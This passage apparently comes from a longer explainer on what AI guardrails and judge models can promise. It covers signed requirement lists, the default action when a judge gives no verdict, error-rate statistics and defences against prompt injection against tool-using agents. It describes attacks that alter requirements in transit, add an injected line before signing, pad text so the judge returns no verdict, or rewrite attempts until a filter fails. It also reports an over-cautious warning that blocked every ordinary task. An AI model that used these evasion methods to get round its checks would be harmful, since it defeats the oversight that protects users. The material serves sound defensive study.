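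A check can run exactly as declared but apply requirements that were already corrupted. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in systems where several agents share a task. The first agent reads the user's request and writes instructions for two workers. Another agent combines the workers' proposals into a decision, such as a payment schedule. A requirement can disappear or change whenever one agent passes it to the next.

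In the signed version of this system, the first agent quotes each requirement from the request and adds a condition that a program can test, such as a maximum total. Ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the request and signs the resulting list. It later checks the signature and tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it. If it fails again, the system takes no action.

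The researchers compared this with other ways of passing on the requirements, using 48 small invented tasks. The table shows how often a system built on Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

| How the agents pass on requirements | Unsafe decisions without an attack | Unsafe decisions when an attacker changes a requirement in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary, no check | 62.5% | 91.7% |
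| Structured list, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Structured list, checked by a model | 18.8% | 52.1% |
| Unsigned list of conditions, checked by code | 14.6% | 79.2% |
| Signed list of conditions, checked by code | 14.6% | 0% |

Without a signature, the code ran correctly but enforced the attacker's version of the requirement. With a signature, it rejected every altered list, as expected from how signatures work. None of these tasks succeeded, however. The system abstained in 97.9% of the runs and failed for another reason in the rest, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work can still do so.

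Chen and colleagues also compared the code with a model that checked the same decisions against the same lists. The model's verdicts were recorded but had no effect. In two attacks that left the list intact but misled the later agents, the first decision broke a requirement in 61 runs. The code flagged 48 of these decisions (78.7%) and the model flagged 36 (59.0%). On 28 correct decisions, the code's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the model's. This comparison used only Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap.

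The code's tests were exact, but it missed 13 of the 61 decisions because some of the lists were wrong. Without an attack, the first agent correctly captured the main requirement in only 81% of the lists. When the researchers supplied correct lists, no unsafe decision got through under any of these attacks.

This makes the first agent an obvious target. In a further experiment, the researchers added one line to the text it reads before the code signs the list. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the agent to leave it out.

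| Model | Unsafe decisions without an attack | Unsafe decisions with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.7% | 97.2% |

All 76 unsafe decisions under this attack came from lists that were already corrupt when the code signed them, and the signatures were valid. The rule about quotations didn't help because the attacker's line was part of the text, so the agent could quote it word for word. The medication check would have the same problem if a program extracting the leaflet's limits recorded eight tablets a day instead of six and signed the result. Every later check would then run correctly but allow eight tablets a day.

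The researchers also tested a set of rules that code can apply before signing. The most useful rule blocks signing unless the list covers every sentence of the request that contains a word such as "must". Together the rules stopped all 76 unsafe decisions. But the researchers had taken some of the rules' word lists from the attacks, so an attacker who used different wording might get past them. For the three models, the rules also blocked 46%, 11% and 22% of requests without an attack, although some of those would have ended in an unsafe decision.

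### When there is no verdict

A check sometimes returns nothing that the software can use. The judge model may take too long, the connection may fail, or the reply may be in the wrong format. The judge can also refuse to assess the material, which is often the kind it was trained to avoid.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 800 responses to harmful requests in English and Somali as refusals, compliance or unclear. Claude declined to label 34 (4.25%). Dahir labelled these by hand and found 14 refusals, 3 that complied with the harmful request, and 17 that were unclear, mostly because they were written in poor Somali. In a live check, releasing the unlabelled responses would have let through all 3 harmful ones, and blocking all 34 would have withheld 14 refusals that were safe to send.

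Four other calls failed for technical reasons and succeeded when retried. A retry is less likely to help after a refusal, because the judge would read the same material again.

A judge model is more likely to return no verdict on long texts, which can exceed the time limit, and on harmful ones, which it may refuse to assess. If the software treats a missing verdict as safe, someone who wants an unsafe output released can try to prevent a verdict, for example by adding a lot of irrelevant text.

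In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work, each check returns pass, reject or "incapacity", which means that the check couldn't assess the work. A check can return incapacity only if it was called incorrectly or if one of its own reference files is missing or unreadable. If the agent submits an empty or malformed file, the check returns reject, so the agent can't avoid a rejection by submitting nothing.

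Operators also have to decide how to count missing verdicts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends recording them as "unevaluated" and leaving them out of the compliance rate. Suppose a check examines 1,000 actions, finds that 931 comply with the policy and 19 don't, and returns no verdict on the other 50. Counting the 50 as compliant gives a rate of 98.1%, while counting them as violations gives 93.1%. Leaving them out gives 98.0%, but this is accurate only if they comply at about the same rate as the rest. If half of them are violations, the true rate is 95.6%, so an operator should report the number of missing verdicts along with the rate.

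### Releasing, blocking or escalating by default

The software needs a default action for outputs without a verdict. Suppose the medication check returns no verdict on 1,000 of 100,000 answers, and 20 of those 1,000 are unsafe. The table shows what each default would do.

| Default | Unsafe answers released | Safe answers withheld | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 0 | None |
| Block | 0 | 980 | None |
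| Escalate to a person | 0, if the reviewers make no mistakes | 0, but 980 arrive late | About 33 hours of work at two minutes per answer |

If p is the share of these answers that are unsafe, blocking is better than releasing when

p × (cost of releasing an unsafe answer) > (1 − p) × (cost of withholding a safe one)

If the probability p that an answer is unsafe is 2%, withholding it is better than releasing it when an unsafe release would do more than 49 times as much harm as withholding a safe answer. That is probably true if the answer could lead to an overdose, but probably not if the only risk is a rude word. Escalating answers for review is best when the average burden of a review is smaller than the average harm from either releasing or withholding them by default.

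*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a check that looks for confidential data in what developers send to coding agents. The check blocks the message if the judge takes longer than 10 seconds, the service fails or the judge's reply is unreadable. The paper's reason is that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

*BACGUARD* (2026), which protects web applications from users who try to reach data they have no right to see, takes the opposite approach in one case. When its fixed rules don't recognise part of an application, it lets the request through, because blocking might disable something harmless. Operators can choose to block instead, but this causes false alarms until the software has mapped the whole application. They can also send unresolved cases to a language model, which handled all of them correctly in the paper's evaluation. That model can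 time out or refuse, so operators still need a default for those cases.

Blocking an action can be dangerous when the action is meant to make something safer. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a command to stop a machine. Its software blocks a command to resume work if it can't confirm that the conditions for it still hold, but accepts any correctly formed command to stop, even when the data it would normally consult is out of date or unavailable. The operator's policy defines which commands count as stops, so an agent can't bypass the stricter check by relabelling another command as a stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a check for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when it fails, but can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

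Some systems can wait if a verification request fails. *AGM* (2026) describes a robot whose software holds and tries again after a pause, up to a time limit. The delay does little harm when a robot is sorting objects on a table, but a chat user may give up after a few seconds.

Escalating to human reviewers works only while they can keep up. An attacker who can cause missing verdicts can flood them with cases, as forged evidence could in the tests of security software. Reviewers can also make mistakes, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they let most of the dangerous commands through.

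A crash must not be able to bypass the default, whatever it is. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller should not carry out the language model's original action if the program that checks it has stopped. Except for emergency actions, the robot should be unable to move without that program's approval.

### Why integrity still matters

If a fully attested guard can miss 46% of unsafe content, attestation may seem to be of little use. But a measured miss rate only describes a live system if the system actually runs the judge as tested. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% in testing, but a fault means that only 70% of outputs reach it. If the skipped outputs are as likely to be unsafe as the others, the check's real recall is

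0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The miss rate is then 37%, not 10%. It would be even higher if the fault mainly affected long answers and these were more often unsafe. Testing the judge again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would still score 90%.

Attestation can show that the model tested is the one used in the live system. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators identify KNOX's judge by its hash and run the same model on their own examples. If a later attestation contains the same hash, the developer hasn't quoted one model's results while running a cheaper one. Jin and colleagues want users to accept proofs only for guards that researchers have tested thoroughly, because most users can't assess a guard from its code. In both cases, the measured error rate still applies only to outputs similar to those in the test.

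The value of attestation depends on who needs convincing. A company that controls its own servers can answer most of the five questions with ordinary logs and tests, and may gain more by spending the money on a better judge. A user of a stranger's agent has no access to those logs, so the guard's published recall means little to them without some proof that the guard is running.

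## What measured error rates allow anyone to promise

Suppose the medication assistant writes 100,000 answers in a month, and 1% of them recommend a dose that the leaflet doesn't support. The check has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 990 | 1,940 |
| Released | 50 | 98,010 | 98,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

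The check releases 50 unsafe answers and raises 990 false alarms. About 0.05% of the released answers are unsafe, compared with 1% without the check. Slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms, because there are 99 times as many safe answers as unsafe ones.

The 0.05% depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe before the check, as well as on the judge. If 10% of the answers were unsafe, the same check would release 500 of them, and about 0.56% of the released answers would be unsafe. An operator who promises that a particular share of released answers will be unsafe is therefore also predicting what users will ask and what the assistant will write.

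### Repeated attempts

The 1,000 unsafe answers might come from 1,000 people who each asked once, or from 50 people who each wanted an unsafe answer and tried 20 times. If every attempt has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

On average, 32 of the 50 people would then get an unsafe answer. The check releases 50 unsafe answers in either case, so its error rates don't show the difference.

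Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may never pass, however often someone repeats them. Suppose 5 of the 50 people have a request that passes half the time, and the other 45 have requests that never pass. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but only about 5 people succeed. People can also learn from each refusal. If every refusal raised the chance of passing by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 24% on the twentieth, about 96% of people would succeed.

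Some evidence supports both effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of this. The attacker in the AttriGuard tests gained nothing from attempts beyond the first 200, but some blocked requests got past GPT-6 Astra in eight queries or fewer.

An operator therefore can't use the miss rate alone to calculate the risk from determined users. It has to let testers adapt to the check's verdicts and report how many succeed within a stated number of attempts. It can also reduce the risk by limiting attempts. If the service suspended people after five flagged answers, the chance of success in the independent case would fall from 64% to 23% for those who couldn't open another account.

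### What a test sample supports

Suppose a judge reads 300 unsafe answers in a test and misses none. Its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)^300, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

The test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most about 1%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. The judge would need to catch all of 3,000 unsafe answers to support a miss rate of at most 0.1%, which would mean about one unsafe release a month in the medication case.

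The bound holds only for the population that the answers came from. A sample of last month's ordinary answers gives no bound for bedtime stories, a new version of the assistant or text written to fool the judge. The bound also requires that the operator drew the answers independently, because 300 rewordings of ten answers contain much less information than 300 separate answers.

Collecting the sample takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of answers are unsafe, people would have to label about 30,000 random answers to find 300 unsafe ones. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would take less work, but it could never reveal the unsafe answers that the judge missed.

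The developer also has to choose the judge and threshold before the test. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of catching all 300 answers. If a developer tried 20 such judges, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one would catch all 300 would be about 64%, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 attempts.

Suppose the medication judge's 95% recall comes from a test in which it caught 285 of 300 unsafe answers. A 95% confidence interval for its miss rate then runs from about 3% to 8%, so the expected number of unsafe releases could be from about 30 to 80.

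A much smaller sample can show that a check is bad. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated check failed none of the conversations. The rule of three puts the check's recall for such defects at no more than 13%.

The judge inside this check flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the notes did not affect the verdict. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed this.

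Some judges limit their errors by declining to answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person. The researchers set the threshold using labelled examples, so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit with, for instance, 95% confidence. This guarantee again requires the examples to be independent.

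Such a guarantee limits the total of misses and false alarms, so it is weak when unsafe outputs are rare. The medication judge makes 1,040 errors in 100,000 answers, while a judge that called every answer safe would make only 1,000. That second judge would satisfy a 1% limit on errors even though it catches no unsafe answers. An operator who wants to limit unsafe releases needs a separate limit on misses.

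### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

In practice, the operator doesn't know that 1% of the answers are unsafe. It knows only that the check flagged 1.94% of them, nearly twice the true share. If π is the share of unsafe answers, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the expected flag rate is

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for screening tests:

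π = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the medication case, this gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is the correct share.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in r and f. The paper reports simulations of a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled examples. The new interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

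The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the operator measured the medication judge's recall on 300 unsafe answers and its false-alarm rate on 1,000 safe ones. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, without its adjustment for small samples, then gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either side of the estimate that 1% of answers are unsafe. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 99% of the answers are safe. Labelling more unsafe answers would hardly narrow the margin, but measuring the false-alarm rate on 10,000 safe answers would reduce it to about 0.2 points.

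The correction can matter a lot for rare events. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms, with a recall of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At those error rates, the formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged. The paper's main conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

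An operator making a promise may care less about the exact rate than about whether it exceeds a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test for this. The test uses a judge's estimated recall and false-alarm rate, and adjusts its cut-off for the uncertainty of estimating them from a small labelled set.

The correction fails if r and f are equal. The check then flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often, so the flag rate contains no information and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states an equivalent condition in its own notation. The coffee brand's check flagged nothing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction of a zero flag rate could have recovered the 23 defects.

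### When the error rates have changed

The formula assumes that the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in use as in the test. The share of unsafe answers can change without biasing the estimate, as Lee and colleagues show, but a change in the judge's error rates biases it.

Suppose the medication judge's recall silently falls to 50% because the assistant has started to write in a different style. The check now flags 500 unsafe answers and 990 safe ones, or 1.49% of the total. If the operator still uses a recall of 95%, the formula gives

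(0.0149 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) ≈ 0.005

The assistant is writing as many unsafe answers as before, and 500 have got through. But the operator would conclude that the share of unsafe answers had halved to about 0.5%, and that about 26 had got through.

Recall can fall further than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

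Reusing old error rates can also make the worse of two models look better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

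The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, which made the shared error rates invalid. They were also weak, so r − f was small, and dividing by it magnified the mistake. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals became too wide to show which model was better. Another method, which relies more directly on the human labels, identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when they are poor or differ widely.

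The medication judge separates safe from unsafe answers much better than those judges did, so small errors in its rates would matter less. But no formula can detect that its recall has fallen, because fewer flags could equally mean fewer unsafe answers. The operator can check by having people read a random sample of released answers. In a sample of 1,000, they would usually find at most one unsafe answer at the original recall, and about five after the fall to 50%.

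### Why no check can be perfect for every program

Better testing makes an estimate more reliable, but no design or amount of testing can make some kinds of check possible. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that write and run programs. They start with one dangerous program and also count as dangerous every program that computes the same thing, even if its code is different.

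The paper calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program (no misses) and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones (no false alarms). It proves that no algorithm can be both for all programs.

No guardrail can give the right verdict on every program, because of the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any harmless program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files if and only if A stops. A guardrail that always gave the right verdict on such programs would therefore determine whether A stops for every A, which is impossible.

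Despite this result, a guardrail can be sound if it allows only a short list of fixed, approved programs, although it will block many harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson warn that such a list fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent could then give the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

Limits on running time and memory make the problem solvable in principle, since software can simulate everything the agent might do within them. But the paper shows that this can take an impractical amount of computation. The limits also change what counts as dangerous. If a copy of the dangerous program first wastes enough time to exceed the limit, it does no harm on that computer, but it could do harm on a computer that lets programs run longer.

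Outputs in a restricted domain can be much easier to check. The medication assistant could be limited to a form with three fields: the number of tablets, the hours between doses and the daily maximum. If each field has only a few possible values, a program can compare every combination with the leaflet in advance. The program would then make no errors about the dose, provided somebody had recorded the leaflet's limits correctly.

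Franco and Gershenson extend their conclusion to chatbots by comparing the reader of an answer to a machine that runs whatever program the chatbot gives it. This analogy doesn't prove anything about people who read advice. The theorem also gives no error rate for guardrails. The 50 unsafe releases in the medication case result from the judge's recall, not from undecidability.

### Text that no efficient filter can recognise

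A check might also be possible in principle but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) has two main results of this kind, one for filters on prompts and one for filters on outputs. Both rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open.

For prompts, the attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in text that looks like an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it, so it can't distinguish the harmful prompt from an innocent one. This limit on the filter's running time is realistic because operators usually want a filter that uses less compute than the model it protects.

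The theorem about outputs applies even to filters that use more computation than the model. For every language model, there is another model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart.

These results have strong premises. They assume that the cryptographic puzzles are secure, and they concern models that the researchers built to behave this way. For the theorem about outputs, the researchers also constructed the standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to it. The results about prompts assume that the filter can't fully inspect the model's internals.

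Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such models behave in contrived ways, but they argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop a model built to evade it. But the proofs don't establish their broader conclusion that external filters can't make AI safe. The theorems prove that some models can defeat every efficient filter, but they don't show how well filters work on the models that companies use.

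The paper also notes that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The medication check is close to this case when an answer states its dose plainly, but a check that has to predict the consequences of a complicated business plan, one of the paper's examples, is much further from it.

### The same result from different defences

Two defences can perform equally well in a test and still justify different promises. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested defences for an agent that could transfer money, send emails and delete files. Thirty scenarios included outside text written to make the agent misuse these tools, with 12 versions of the attack in each. Another 20 scenarios were ordinary tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as moving money in the test ledger.

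| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks in which the agent proposed the harmful action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 49% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's prompt | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 20% | 49% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Limits on the details of each action | 7% | 49% | 100% |

The confirmation gate lets a risky action run only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. The agent proposed the harmful action in half of the attacks, but the gate blocked it every time because the platform had no record of confirmation, and an attacker's text can't create one.

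The warning, which tells the agent not to follow instructions in outside text, worked because the agent usually didn't propose the harmful action or left out essential details such as the recipient. This result of zero depends on how one model responds to one prompt, and the same caution kept the agent from completing any ordinary task.

Yin then let an attacker rewrite each failed attack for up to seven rounds. The keyword filter eventually failed in 83% of cases, close to the 79% expected from seven independent attempts with a 20% chance of success each. The limits on details failed more often in the second round, but their failure rate then levelled off at 30%. The warning and the gate still had no failures, and further attempts to break the warning did not succeed.

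The attacks therefore can't show which zero is more reliable without knowledge of how each defence works. The gate should also stop untried attacks, as long as it covers the action and the attacker can't alter the platform's records. No similar argument applies to the warning, because a different model or a new attack might produce a different response.

A second test showed that the gate's protection depends on which actions it covers. Yin combined a version of the gate with the limits on details and ran 576 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Three succeeded (0.5%), compared with 4.3% without a defence and 1.9% with the prompt-based defence. All three changed the user's password. The gate failed to block them because its rule checked for a recipient, and a password change has none.

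The gate's advantage over the prompt-based defence could be due to chance, and on AgentDojo's three other sets of tasks the gate gave no clear benefit over having no defence. A guarantee based on a defence's design therefore applies only to the actions on the defence's list. But the designer can find actions missing from the list and add them, and can state in advance which actions the guarantee covers.

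One of AgentDojo's own defences stopped all 576 attacks but let the agent complete only 25% of its tasks. Yin gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0.7% for the defence's true failure rate. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the attacks were combinations of 16 tasks, nine goals and four attack styles, so they weren't independent.

### Three claims about the medication assistant

After the tests described above, the operator could say, "Our check caught 285 of 300 unsafe answers drawn at random from last month's traffic. We estimate that it misses 3% to 8% of similar answers." The evidence supports this claim, which is limited to answers like those sampled and doesn't cover deliberate attempts to fool the check. The operator would still need logs or attestation to show that the live system runs the tested judge.

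The claim "About 0.05% of the answers you receive recommend a dose the leaflet doesn't support" is harder to defend. The figure combines two estimates, the share of answers that are unsafe and the share of those that the judge misses. Combining the low ends of both ranges, then the high ends, gives roughly 0.01% to 0.14%. The claim also goes out of date if users, the assistant or the judge's recall change. If it included a date and that range, and released answers were sampled regularly, it would be a reasonable estimate of the average. It would not describe the risk from someone who keeps asking until an unsafe answer gets through.

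The evidence contradicts the claim "A safety model checks every answer, so you will never receive an unsafe dose." Attestation might prove that the model checks every answer, but the measured recall implies about 50 unsafe releases a month. Even a test with no misses would only put an upper limit on the miss rate. To promise that no dose will exceed the leaflet's limits, the operator would have to make the assistant give doses only through the fixed form, not in free text, and make sure the software enforces it.
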